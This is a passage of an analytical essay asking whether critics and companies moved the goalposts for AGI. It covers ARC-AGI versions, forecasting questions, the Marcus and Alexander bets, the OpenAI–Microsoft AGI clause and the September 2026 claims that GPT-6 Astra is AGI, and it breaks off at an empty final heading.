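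By December 2024 Chollet had become firmer. Reporting o3's score, he wrote that ARC was "not an acid test for AGI", a point he said he and his colleagues had made dozens of times that year. He added that passing ARC did not amount to achieving AGI and that o3 still failed some very easy tasks. ARC Prize (2025) likewise introduced the second version by describing good benchmarks as indicators of progress. When the third version came out, ARC Prize said that a full score would not be "proof of achieving AGI". It repeated this after Astra scored 99.9%, and said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

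The dates also count in Chollet's favour. He says that the second version had been in development since 2022, long before o3, and that work on the third had begun by December 2024, before the second was out. Readers have only his word for the 2022 date, but they can check his 2019 paper, where he already criticised the grid format as too closed and proposed an interactive one. A solver would ask for new examples and get feedback until it reliably knew the rule, and its score would depend on how much feedback it needed. ARC-AGI-3 follows the same idea, though not exactly.

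Published critics of ARC have mostly objected to things other than moving goalposts. Aguilera Briones comes close to that charge, noting that the second version made the test harder for systems that had beaten the first by using more computing, but worries mainly that the definition may be too closely tied to one kind of abstract puzzle. The tests would then measure skill at such puzzles instead of general intelligence. That was a serious objection when every version used grids. The third version's games weaken it somewhat, although they are still small abstract worlds with fixed rules.

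Part of the suspicion comes from the name, which was just ARC in 2019. A test called ARC-AGI sounds as though passing it should show that a system is AGI. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, called Astra's success great and impressive but "not —despite the name of the task—proof of AGI". He expected it to have many problems with open-ended tasks in the real world. ARC Prize is cautious for a similar reason. It says the games have predictable mechanics and definite goals, while much of life has neither. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and a set of small games is a narrow sample of human skills.

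If an ability is necessary for AGI but not sufficient, a critic can consistently cite a score of 7.8% against a model and still not accept 99.9% as proof. It would be inconsistent to give the higher score no weight, but Chollet did give it some. After Astra's results, he said that progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for AGI, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). His colleague Greg Kamradt said in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model had effectively reached human parity on the benchmark.

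### The test that would satisfy him

Chollet did give a sufficient criterion in the same December 2024 post, writing that we will know AGI is here when it becomes "simply impossible" to create tasks that are easy for regular people but hard for AI. New versions of ARC are legitimate under this criterion because each one tries to find such tasks, and finding them shows that the criterion has not been met. Someone who accepts the criterion in advance does not move the goalposts by continuing to look for such tasks.

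The criterion's weakness is that nobody can observe an impossibility. If ARC Prize spent a year looking for suitable tasks and found none, it could say that it needed to look harder. Chollet has not said how long a search must fail, or whether tasks that need good eyesight or a body would count. The test designers also decide when to stop. In the summary given by TBPN Digest's *ARC Prize launches ARC-AGI v3* (2026), their position in March was that the field can declare AGI when ARC runs out of gaps to test, with a fourth version already begun and a fifth planned. It would be much easier to hold Chollet to a fixed rule, such as two years in which independent teams compete for a prize and fail to find any such task.

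Even without such a rule, the shrinking life of each version suggests that tasks that are easy for people but defeat AI are becoming scarcer. The first version lasted five years before o3, the second less than 15 months before Fable 5, and the third just over five months before Astra. Companies also paid more attention to ARC once it was famous, which may explain part of the change.

ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. Faisal reports that it will focus on an "invention gap", with tasks that require new ideas instead of known ones. After Astra, ARC Prize said it was also considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own abilities. Such tests could change the standard in a way that the earlier versions did not, because ordinary people can work out the rules of a small game but few could improve an AI system.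 AI has already helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which is also beyond nearly everyone.

Tasks that call for small acts of invention may still fit the 2024 criterion. Most people can make up a new game for a bored child or find an unexpected use for a broken umbrella, and AI might turn out to be bad at something similar. ARC Prize can show that most people can do its tasks by trying them on members of the public, as it did for the second and third versions. If most of those people fail, a low AI score on ARC-AGI-4 may be interesting, but Chollet could not use it to deny that AGI has arrived without abandoning his 2024 criterion.

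## Criteria written down in advance in bets and forecasting questions

Bets and forecasting questions usually have a deadline, a judge or both, unlike Chollet's rule for recognising AGI. Anyone can compare their original terms with what people said later, which makes it hard to move the goalposts unnoticed. Having written terms has helped much less in deciding whether a machine has met them.

### The question about "weakly general" AI

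The nearest thing to an agreed minimum for general AI is Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), a question on a public forecasting site that about 1,800 people have tried to answer. It opened in January 2020, before GPT-3 existed, so nobody can have fitted its conditions to a chatbot. There are four:

| Condition | How GPT-4 or GPT-4V did |
|---|---|
| Pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, an award for typed conversation | Unproved: judges took GPT-4 for a person 54% of the time in a simpler test |
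| Score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd schemas, such as WinoGrande, the collection of 44,000 sentences | Narrow miss: 87.5% |
| Reach the 75th percentile in SAT mathematics (a score of 600 in 2016) from images of the pages, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers | High enough score (700), but the other two terms are unproved |
| Explore all 24 rooms of the 1984 video game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play | No evidence that it could |

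One "unified" system has to do all of this. Four specialised programs in a single package would not qualify, because the system should be able, for example, to explain how it solved an SAT problem or name the objects on screen during the game. The question resolves when someone demonstrates such a system or its developers credibly state that it could meet the conditions.

In February 2026 Ethan Mollick, a business professor who writes about AI, counted every condition except the game as met. According to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026), he credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd schemas and GPT-4 with the SAT. These are three different models, and the credit to GPT-3 is doubtful because it scored only about 78% on WinoGrande. A newer model can presumably do whatever its predecessors did, but people tend to assume this without checking. AGI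 Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) warns against crediting one system with what another has done, yet its table of GPT-6 Astra's results has only "prior GPT evidence" for the Turing test.

The SAT condition's limit of ten papers was a sensible precaution against training models specifically for the test, but developers now train models on much of the internet, which contains far more than ten SAT papers. Read strictly, the condition may exclude every leading model, however good it is at mathematics. Developers also rarely disclose their training data, so outsiders couldn't check whether a model meets the limit.

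Montezuma's Revenge was a hard test for programs that learn by trial and error, because a player has to make many careful moves before scoring any points. *Pushing Operator to the Limit with Video Games* argues that the Metaculus question has seemed "resolved in spirit" since 2020, when GPT-3, which writes text, and Agent57, a DeepMind program that plays Atari games, both showed considerable generality. But the rule about a unified system exists to exclude such pairs of separate programs.

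When someone opened a separate betting market, *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, the median Metaculus forecast was October 2025. The forecast had moved to February 2027 by June 2025 and to June 2028 a year later, even though AI had not got worse. Forecasters were probably predicting, in large part, when somebody would test the same system on an old video game and an old school exam and announce the result. One person in the betting market bet against weak AGI because of Montezuma's Revenge and the unified-system rule.

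In July 2026 the question was still open, and the median forecast on Metaculus was back at September 2027. A system that met the conditions would count as only "weakly" general. Metaculus has a separate question about the first general AI system, with a median of November 2030.

### Marcus's five tasks and the later ten

At the end of May 2022, Elon Musk said he expected AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider*, Marcus offered to bet him $100,000 and listed five things he predicted AI would not be able to do in 2029. Musk would win if AI did at least three of them. Other people raised the stake to $500,000. Writing in Fortune with the entrepreneur Vivek Wadhwa, Marcus (2022) accused Musk of misleading the public about how far AI still had to go. Musk had not replied to the offer a week later.

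Marcus found a taker for a different list in December 2024. Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet that AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If he is right, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If he is wrong, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. Both men will donate their own sum whatever happens, so the result only decides who picks the charity. For Brundage to break even, his probability of winning, p, has to satisfy

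$$p \times 2{,}000 = (1-p) \times 20{,}000$$

which gives about 91%. Outsiders were far less confident. In January 2025, 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him 17%.

The terms address several problems that have kept the weak AGI question open. In *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, Marcus and Brundage ask whether each task is technically feasible at a modest cost, suggesting $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks. A task can therefore count even if nobody has built a product that does it. The tasks should not need "10 completely separate systems", but developers may tailor a system to a task to some degree. A panel that both men accept will have broad discretion to decide.

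Here are both lists, with the state of each task in December 2026:

| Task | 2022 | 2024 | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follow a new film and explain its characters and plot | ✓ | ✓ | Plausible, no decisive test |
| Read a new novel and reliably answer questions about it | ✓ | ✓ | Plausible, no decisive test |
| Work as a competent cook in any kitchen | ✓ | | Not shown |
| Write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description | ✓ | ✓ | Length plausible, absence of bugs not shown |
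| Turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form a computer can check | ✓ | ✓ | Strong evidence, no formal trial |
| Write short biographies and obituaries without inventing facts | | ✓ | Plausible, no decisive test |
| Learn almost any new video game within minutes or hours | | ✓ | Strong evidence |
| Write persuasive legal briefs without inventing cases | | ✓ | Plausible, no decisive test |
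| Write books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | | ✓ | Not shown |
| Write screenplays good enough for an Oscar | | ✓ | Not shown |
| Make paradigm-shifting discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize | | ✓ | Arguable, because of mathematics |

In September 2026 Marcus wrote that, as far as he knew, no AI had succeeded at any of the ten. This is hard to accept for video games, since ARC Prize published GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on the ARC-AGI-3 games the same day. Astra also finished the puzzle game Portal in 24 hours at a cost of $571, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours*. The Portal result is weaker evidence that Astra can learn something new, since walkthroughs have been online for years.

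The task also includes solving original puzzles. *My Text-Based Adventure Benchmark Cracked by Claude Opus 5* describes a ten-room text adventure that James wrote from scratch to test models. To escape, the player must find three keys and work out a rotating room controlled by a crank elsewhere. Claude Opus 5 solved it in August, but James had been writing about the game since April, so some of his descriptions could have been in the model's training data. Judges might still say that small grid games and text adventures don't count as "almost any" video game.

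For proofs, the best evidence comes from OpenAI. Around the time of Astra's release, the company disclosed a proposed solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations for flowing fluids. By OpenAI's account, which AGI Society reports, an internal model produced the proof, and Astra then put it into a form that a computer could check. That was one proof, chosen by OpenAI, whereas Marcus's original wording was "arbitrary proofs". After a mathematician raised concerns, he and Brundage settled on 20 papers from different fields that rely only on results already in computer-readable libraries, or within a short distance of them. The system has to get all 20 right. This is admirably clear but quite harsh, because a system that succeeded on 95% of such papers would pass only about a third of the time:

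$$0.95^{20} \approx 36\%$$

The coding criterion is harder to judge. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that AI systems have completed programming tasks that would take a week, so a program of 10,000 lines is probably within reach. But almost no software of that size is free of bugs, so the criterion, read literally, requires more than most professional programmers achieve.

Clark also describes Anthropic's experiments with a four-legged robot. In August 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 could not do the tasks at all, and people with access to the model took 181 minutes. In May 2026, Opus 4.7 did all of them by itself in under ten minutes, except for repositioning a ball, which it couldn't do properly. Despite this large improvement, cooking in a stranger's kitchen needs much finer control and is still a long way off.

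Marcus never said how many mistakes a system may make on the tasks with films, novels, biographies and legal briefs. A model that correctly answers 97 out of 100 questions about a new novel probably does better than most readers, but someone who expects software to be dependable could call it unreliable. Judges with broad discretion can settle this for the 2024 bet, but the 2022 offer has no judges because Musk never took it up and the two men never agreed on detailed rules.

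Even a person grading their own prediction can find the wording unclear. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) revisits its writer's January 2026 prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal that year. By August the writer had decided that the prediction was clearly wrong, then looked more closely and found the case more ambiguous.

### Whether Marcus raised the bar

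Marcus's second list is harder overall. A system that did only the four tasks on both lists would meet the 2022 bet's threshold with one task to spare, but would complete only four of the eight tasks needed for the 2027 bet. Three of the new tasks, the books, the screenplays and the discoveries, are beyond nearly everyone. A system that failed all three could score at most seven, so Brundage can win only if AI does at least one of them.

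His best hope is mathematics. If AI can do all seven other tasks, the bet may depend on whether the judges accept a proof as a Nobel-calibre scientific discovery. There is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, and solving a famous problem does not necessarily shift a paradigm. The judges would also have to check that each proof met the bet's requirements of "little or no human involvement" and a modest cost.

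In other ways Marcus made the test easier. He and Brundage left out cooking, probably the hardest of the original five tasks, and everything else physical, partly so that the bet would not depend on progress in hardware. Other changes mainly made the terms more precise. An obituary, for instance, must match those in the New York Times for length and quality. The film task now also requires a system to know when to laugh and to avoid spoilers in its summary.

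Marcus and Brundage also draw a more modest conclusion from the new list, saying only that completing eight of the ten tasks would be "strong evidence" of generality. In 2022 Marcus had offered to pay Musk for a prediction about AGI if AI did three tasks, which comes close to treating those tasks as sufficient for AGI. The new tasks came from earlier lists covering both AGI and "intelligence on par with leading humans", which explains why they include winning prizes. One reader pointed out at the time that winning these prizes would show much more than AGI.

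None of this moved the goalposts, because no system had met the 2022 terms when Marcus wrote the new ones, and Brundage agreed to them. Forecasters favoured Marcus for 2027, but in the same snapshot they gave a 96% chance that AI would do at least three of the five original tasks before 2030. If it does and Marcus then points to the second list, it will be fair to accuse him of moving the goalposts.

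In June 2024 he tightened the 2022 offer by adding that a single system must do the three tasks, since three separate ones "would obviously not count as general". He marked and dated the addition, and it fits his original explanation that one or two tasks would not show generality. But someone who had read only the 2022 wording could reasonably have thought that three separate programs would qualify.

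*2025 in AI predictions* quotes Marcus's forecast that no single system would do more than four of the ten tasks on the newer list by the end of 2025. In *Superhuman AGI is not nigh*, he had likewise allowed that AI might manage some items on an earlier list by then, but doubted it would manage them all. He should therefore be able to concede individual tasks, such as the video games, and still expect to win.

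### Five pictures and a three-year bet

Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, made a smaller bet in June 2022 about compositionality, the ability to combine the parts of a description correctly. OpenAI's new image generator, DALL-E 2, often drew all the parts but combined them wrongly, for example by giving an astronaut the lipstick meant for a fox. Alexander thought ordinary progress would soon fix this. A commenter called Vitor replied that truly solving it seemed "AI-complete", meaning about as hard as building a generally intelligent machine.

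They agreed to test the best image generator of June 2025 on five descriptions:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman carries a raven on her shoulder and the raven holds a key
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
- digital art of a child crossing a desert on a llama with a bell on its tail
- a 3D picture of an astronaut holding a fox that wears lipstick
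- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral with a red basketball

The generator would make ten images for each description. Alexander would win $100 if at least three descriptions had an image that was correct "in every particular". The writer Gwern would settle any disagreement.

The bet was about making images, which GPT-4V could not do. A win would show that a system could turn a moderately complicated sentence into a matching picture at least some of the time, but not that it understood pictures.

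The terms were generous because the generator had to succeed only "some of the time". A generator with a 10% chance of getting each image right would have a 65% chance of at least one success in ten images, and about a 77% chance of succeeding on three or more of the five descriptions. With only one image per description, its chance of succeeding on three or more would be under 1%. Vitor realised soon after making the bet that the best-of-ten rule made the task too easy, but he didn't try to withdraw.

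In September 2022, Alexander claimed victory in *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, giving Google's Imagen three out of five. Imagen refused to draw people, so he had replaced them with robots, a substitution the original terms did not mention. He accepted one robot as a farmer because it was wearing a hat. Readers objected, and Edwin Chen of the data-labelling company Surge AI asked his professional graders, who accepted only the cat. The llama's bell looked more like a globe, and the basketball was more orange than red. Alexander withdrew his claim and left the bet open.

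| Date | Generator | Descriptions correct |
|---|---|---|
| June 2022 | DALL-E 2 | 0 |
| September 2022 | Imagen | 3 (Alexander), 1 (Surge AI) |
| January 2024 | DALL-E 3 | 2 (Chen) |
| Late 2024 | Imagen 3 | 3 (Alexander), 4 (a LessWrong reader) |
| June 2025 | GPT-4o | 5 (Alexander) |

The graders disagreed even about terms as concrete as these. In *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3*, the LessWrong reader accepted every picture except the raven, while Alexander, assessing a similar set, also rejected the fox because it had no lipstick. Forecasters on the Metaculus question *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander’s bet on compositionality* (2022) put the chance of success in 2023 at 90%, but Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, ruled that both generators had failed. Forecasters had to predict how strict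 Chen would be as well as how good the generators would become.

By June 2025 the bet was largely settled. Alexander reports in *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* that GPT-4o got all five pictures right on the first try, and Gwern agreed that Alexander had won. Alexander concluded that earlier generators had got some pictures right partly by coincidence, so the strict graders had been correct to reject those pictures. He also took the result as support for his view that understanding is just matching deeper patterns. The bet gives that view some support, since Vitor had thought success would need a real model of the world, but it can't show how GPT-4o produced the pictures.

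In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus conceded that Alexander had won the bet as written but denied that AI had mastered compositionality. The five descriptions had been public for three years, so developers could have trained their models on them. Marcus asked GPT-4o for an image of five characters on a stage, including a one-armed person, a five-legged dog and a three-headed bear. GPT-4o failed four times in a row and did not spot its own errors. Alexander himself had found a failure when he requested a fox holding a basketball, reading a newspaper and carrying a raven.

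Training on the five descriptions can't explain all of the progress, because GPT-4o also succeeded on Marcus's new description of a scientist in a nightclub with a red basketball on top of a blue frisbee. Its failures were on descriptions with more parts or very unusual bodies. GPT-4o had evidently learned to combine a few things correctly in general, but not as many as a careful illustrator could.

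Marcus did not move the goalposts here. He was not a party to the bet, and he had already written in June 2022 that the general ability mattered, not success on specific descriptions. Vitor accepted terms far easier than "truly solving" the problem, so he could pay the $100 without agreeing that a generally intelligent machine existed.

Marcus offered Alexander a new bet, predicting that failures obvious to a teenager would still be easy to find at the end of 2027. The offer resembles Chollet's rule and, like it, doesn't specify who would search for the failures or for how long. Marcus and Alexander would need to agree on both before the bet could be settled.

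## The AGI declarations of September 2026 and the OpenAI and Microsoft contract

Far more was at stake in OpenAI's contracts with Microsoft than in these bets. From 2019 until April 2026, Microsoft stood to lose valuable rights if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI had written the best-known definition of AGI, would be the one to announce that it had succeeded, and would benefit from doing so.

### From the charter to $100 billion

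OpenAI published its charter in April 2018. Any highly autonomous system that outperforms people at most economically valuable work is an AGI under the charter's economic definition.

When Microsoft first invested in OpenAI, in July 2019, OpenAI said it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" to pay for computing, according to Willison's *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (2026). Under the AGI clause, Microsoft's commercial rights to OpenAI's technology would end if OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI's board would decide when that had happened, according to Huxiu's Chinese essay *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* ("GPT-6 is already so strong, why do we still refuse to call it AGI?", 2026). The clause suited OpenAI's mission of making AGI benefit everyone, because investors could profit from pre-AGI products but no single company would own AGI.

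It also gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early and Microsoft a reason to object, and the charter's wording was open to dispute. For example, a system might outperform people at most kinds of job while those jobs accounted for less than half of all wages.

The companies' 2023 agreement reportedly replaced this with a profit threshold. AGI would be achieved only when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors could claim, about $100 billion. These terms come from a December 2024 report by The Information, quoted by Willison and based on documents that OpenAI gave investors.

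This profit threshold makes more sense as a guarantee of repayment, since Microsoft would keep its rights until OpenAI could pay its early investors everything they were due. It makes little sense as a test of intelligence, because a narrow product that sold advertising extremely well could pass, and a brilliant system could fail if competitors sold something equally good for less.

The deal had also barred Microsoft from pursuing AGI on its own and capped the size of the models it could train (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *Microsoft, freed from relying on OpenAI, joins the race for ‘superintelligence’*).

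### The expert panel and its removal

In October 2025 the companies agreed that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI alone, and that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration (Microsoft, 2025). The deal also made a declaration much less risky for Microsoft, because it could now use OpenAI's models and products until 2032 even if they were AGI. Microsoft could also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, and it held about 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth roughly $135 billion.

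| Terms | What would establish AGI | What Microsoft would lose | What OpenAI would gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | A decision by OpenAI's board | Commercial rights to the technology | Control of AGI |
| 2023, as reported | Systems able to earn about $100 billion in profits | The same rights, but only after that point | The same control, but later |
| October 2025 | A declaration by OpenAI, verified by the panel | Exclusivity, its share of OpenAI's revenue and access to secret research methods | An end to the payments, and freedom to sell through other clouds |
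| April 2026 | Nothing, since no term depends on AGI | Nothing | Nothing |

Under the October terms, Microsoft would lose access to the research methods in 2030 if the panel had not verified AGI by then. The revenue share had no such date. It was 20%, according to the news report *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*, so a verified AGI would have saved OpenAI $2 billion for every $10 billion of revenue the share covered. Microsoft would have recovered a little of this as a part-owner of OpenAI.

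A panel was an improvement on a board judging its own company, but the October announcement did not name the panel's members or quote the definition they would use. In February 2026, when OpenAI announced new funding and partners, it published a joint statement with Microsoft saying that the contractual definition and the process for applying it were unchanged (OpenAI, 2026). The statement did not quote the definition either, so outsiders could not have checked the panel's work.

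Meanwhile, the heads of both companies were dismissing the term. According to The Decoder, Microsoft's Satya Nadella was scornful in February 2025 of companies awarding themselves an AGI milestone, and Altman called AGI "not a super useful term" that August. Nadella may well have been right, but he also had a financial interest, since Microsoft could only lose money from a declaration.

Two months after the joint statement, the companies dropped the AGI trigger. Under the terms Microsoft (2026) announced on 27 April, its licence still runs to 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI keeps paying the same percentage until 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison took this to mean that the AGI clause was no longer in effect.

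### What Brockman and Huang declared

Just over four months later, on 3 September, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The company's president, Greg Brockman, ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era", according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* quotes him giving this as his own view: "For me personally, I do think we're there". In The Next Web's *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived* (2026), he leaves it "up to the reader" to decide whether Astra qualifies.

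When a reporter asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI, Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and was now a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report in The New Stack quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*. Siegler thought this made AGI a marketing term.

Brockman came closest to a definition in Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the release. He thought the real question was whether a system "operates the way you would expect for a real AI", learning from its users and adapting to their needs. He considered it a detail whether the system stored memories in its weights or in written notes. Hendrycks and colleagues disagree because they think such workarounds hide a missing ability. Brockman also predicted that either the previous model, Astra or the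 next one would cross "most people's AGI threshold". A survey could check that forecast about public opinion, but the forecast does not define the threshold.

He had once expected AGI to arrive in a single moment that everyone would recognise, but he told Fortune (2026) that it had come in bits and pieces, and that it was reasonable to call Astra the first AGI.

His colleagues gave different answers at almost the same time. Huxiu reports that about a week earlier, Altman had told TIME that OpenAI was not quite at AGI but would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, said the company was 80% of the way there. On a podcast, Altman called AGI an "irrelevant marketing term" and said declaring it would have no significance, according to Information Age. These statements do not contradict each other outright, because each man may have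 had a different threshold in mind, but OpenAI's leaders were not applying a shared definition of AGI.

Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia makes most of the chips used to train AI, was less hesitant. On 6 September he posted "AGI has arrived" and congratulated OpenAI. He credited 100,000 Nvidia chips, after deleting a post that put the number at 300,000 (Roytburg, 2026, *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*). He also said 400,000 more were coming. The same day, OpenAI's chief scientist called for extreme caution and voluntary slowdowns (The Next Web, 2026, *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming*).

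Huang gave no definition this time. In March he had agreed with the podcaster Lex Fridman that AGI already existed, after Fridman proposed the unusual test of whether AI could start a technology company and make it worth $1 billion (Fortune, 2026). In August, according to TechSpot, Huang called the AGI milestone senseless and said AGI had already arrived for certain tasks. AGI cannot have arrived in September if it had already been achieved in March, and intelligence limited to certain tasks is not general.

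There is also little sign that any AI has passed Fridman's test. Huxiu's essay describes an AI that ran a small shop in San Francisco by itself. The AI fell behind on the rent, approved staff leave too freely and lost $62,000 in four months. One shop proves very little, and many human owners lose money at first, but this one was nowhere near the billion-dollar company the test requires.

Both men had a financial interest in the claim. OpenAI was valued at more than $852 billion and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Nvidia earns more when companies believe that more chips will bring more intelligence. They may still be right, but their interest is a reason to ask how they define AGI. Elon Musk has interests of his own, but he made a prediction that people can check. According to Huxiu's *事实上，AGI不会按照我们想象的方式到来* (2026), he said two days before the Astra briefing that by the end of 2027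 AI should be able to do all digital work, meaning every task that does not require physically changing the world.

### Which tests Astra had taken

On 10 September the AGI Society published a comparison of Astra with tests of general intelligence that researchers had proposed over the years. It pointed out that neither Brockman nor Huang had "specified a particular definition, test, or evidentiary threshold". Astra had near-perfect results on the ARC-AGI-3 games, at least with the more favourable harness, and OpenAI reported many others:

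| Test | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol | Best Claude model listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 (very hard mathematics) | 97.6% | 83.0% | 87.8% |
| OSWorld 2.0 (using ordinary software) | 72.6% | 65.7% | 70.2% |
| Agents' Last Exam (computer use) | 59.3% | 53.6% | 55.5% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 (programming) | 57.9% | 37.3% | 55.8% |
| AutomationBench (professional tasks) | 41.4% | 18.1% | 31.4% |
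| Humanity's Last Exam, with tools (academic questions) | 57.2% | not listed | 65.0% |
| Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index (several tests combined) | 61.2 | 60.9 | 65.7 |

Astra also helped prove that infinitely many pairs of primes are no more than 186 apart. Mathematicians had recently proved this for a gap of 240.

Brockman emphasised computer use more than any other ability. Earlier models usually needed a purpose-built connection to each program, whereas Astra can look at the screen and use a mouse and keyboard as a person does. It took about 40 minutes per task on OSWorld, compared with 75 for its predecessor. OSWorld gives partial credit, so Astra's score of 72.6% does not mean that it finished that share of the tasks.

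The lower scores matter more to the charter's definition than the mathematics results do. Very few people earn their living by proving theorems, while many do the kind of work that AutomationBench imitates, where Astra scored 41.4%. That score doesn't settle whether Astra meets the definition, because OpenAI's tables compare it with other models and not with people. A score of 41.4% would be impressive if skilled workers scored 30%, but far below the charter's standard if they scored 95%.

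Claude Fable 5.1 scored higher than Astra on Humanity's Last Exam and on the combined index, so anyone who calls Astra an AGI because of its general level of ability would have trouble explaining why Fable 5.1 isn't one too.

Several of the tests on the AGI Society's list are much more practical. In the Wozniak Coffee Test, a machine has to enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee, which Astra could attempt only by controlling a robot. In the Robot Student Test, it has to earn a university degree. The Nilsson Employment Test requires a machine to do the jobs that people are paid to do, so it is the closest to the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. OpenAI's results for professional work are only an indirect substitute for this test.

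The Society had evidence only from earlier GPT models for the Turing test and the Lovelace Test, which requires a system to create something that its designers cannot explain from its design. Its objection to crediting one system with the results of several also applies to OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof, which came from a more capable internal model.

The objection is weaker for two models from the same company, and Astra would very probably pass a five-minute Turing test. But the test would be easy to run, and it is reasonable to expect people who announce Astra as a historic event to run it.

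### How long a task Astra can finish

The best case for Astra comes from long projects. Ethan Mollick, who had early access, said it could do complex work by itself for days. His example was a website where visitors walk around the Library of Alexandria in about 250 BC, read its scrolls and choose between historians' theories of its decline. Astra had to combine programming, historical research and design to build it. But according to Huxiu's essay, which describes the project, nearly all such success stories came from people with early access or a partnership with OpenAI.

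A more systematic measure is the time horizon, explained in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, estimates how long each task in its collection takes a human expert. It then fits a curve showing how a model's chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The curve can be written as

$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{b}}$$

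Here t is the time a human expert needs, h is the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time, and b determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. Both t and h are measured in expert time, so a model with a 12-hour horizon may spend minutes or days on a 12-hour task.

Huxiu's essay gives Astra's horizon as 12 hours for a 50% chance of success but only 70 minutes for 80%, which makes b about 0.6. If the same curve held at higher levels of reliability, Astra would succeed 90% of the time on tasks of about 18 minutes and 95% of the time on tasks of about five minutes. These last two figures are rough extrapolations.

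People also fail more often on longer tasks. These figures alone don't show whether Astra's success rate falls faster than a skilled person's, which is what matters for AGI. They do show that quoting only the 12 hours would be misleading. Getting half of all day-long jobs wrong would be unacceptable for an accountant, but the same success rate could be very useful to a mathematician who can check each proof by computer.

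### The replies

Marcus answered Huang within hours. Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent* quotes him as saying that Huang had offered "no evidence and no definitions" and that the post was an attempt to take over a scientific question "by corporate fiat". The first complaint is plainly correct. Marcus was more generous about Astra itself. In remarks reproduced in gleem's *On Progress Toward AGI*, he said he felt vindicated that Astra built symbolic models of the world, as he had long argued AI should.

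Forrester's article accuses Marcus of moving the goalposts because he helped write the definition of AGI by Hendrycks and colleagues but answered Huang with the ten tasks from his bet with Brundage. Some of those tasks do look more like tests of superintelligence, as the article says. But Marcus agreed to them ten months before the definition came out, so he did not invent a harder test after Astra had passed an easier one. And no one has shown that Astra scores the 100% that the definition requires.

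Toby Walsh of the University of New South Wales told Information Age he was sure people would find "trivial things that an eight-year-old can do" that Astra could not. This is close to Chollet's rule for recognising AGI, and anyone with access to Astra can test it by trying tasks that eight-year-olds find easy. Rebecca Johnson of the University of Sydney argued that Astra has not achieved AGI because the term has no definition stable enough to judge it by. She has a good point about the term, but it shows only that nobody can establish whether Astra is an AGI.

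Yann LeCun's objections predate Astra. In an April 2026 lecture, described in Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026), he said that language models "fool us into thinking they are smart" because they can manipulate language. He also rejects the term AGI because he considers human intelligence itself quite specialised. If he is right, a machine could match us at everything and still not be general. In a talk transcribed in Language Log's *AMI not AGI?*, he called for systems that learn how the world works from sensory input, remember consistently and plan. But his remark about being fooled applies mainly to conversation, and Astra's best results came from games and mathematics, where fluent language does not help much.

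The pioneers who had popularised the term AGI disagreed when Musser interviewed them. Goertzel had been using Astra and found that it did only what he could already do, but faster, and that it lacked a creative spark. This is a surprising reason to deny that it has human-level intelligence, because matching a leading AI researcher would easily satisfy most definitions. His objection makes more sense given his older view that an AGI needs the potential to learn anything. Joscha Bach wanted a system that learned and reasoned much better than people after reading far less, which would be superhuman. Agüera y Arcas still thought AGI had arrived years earlier, with the first large language models.

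### Whether OpenAI moved the goalposts

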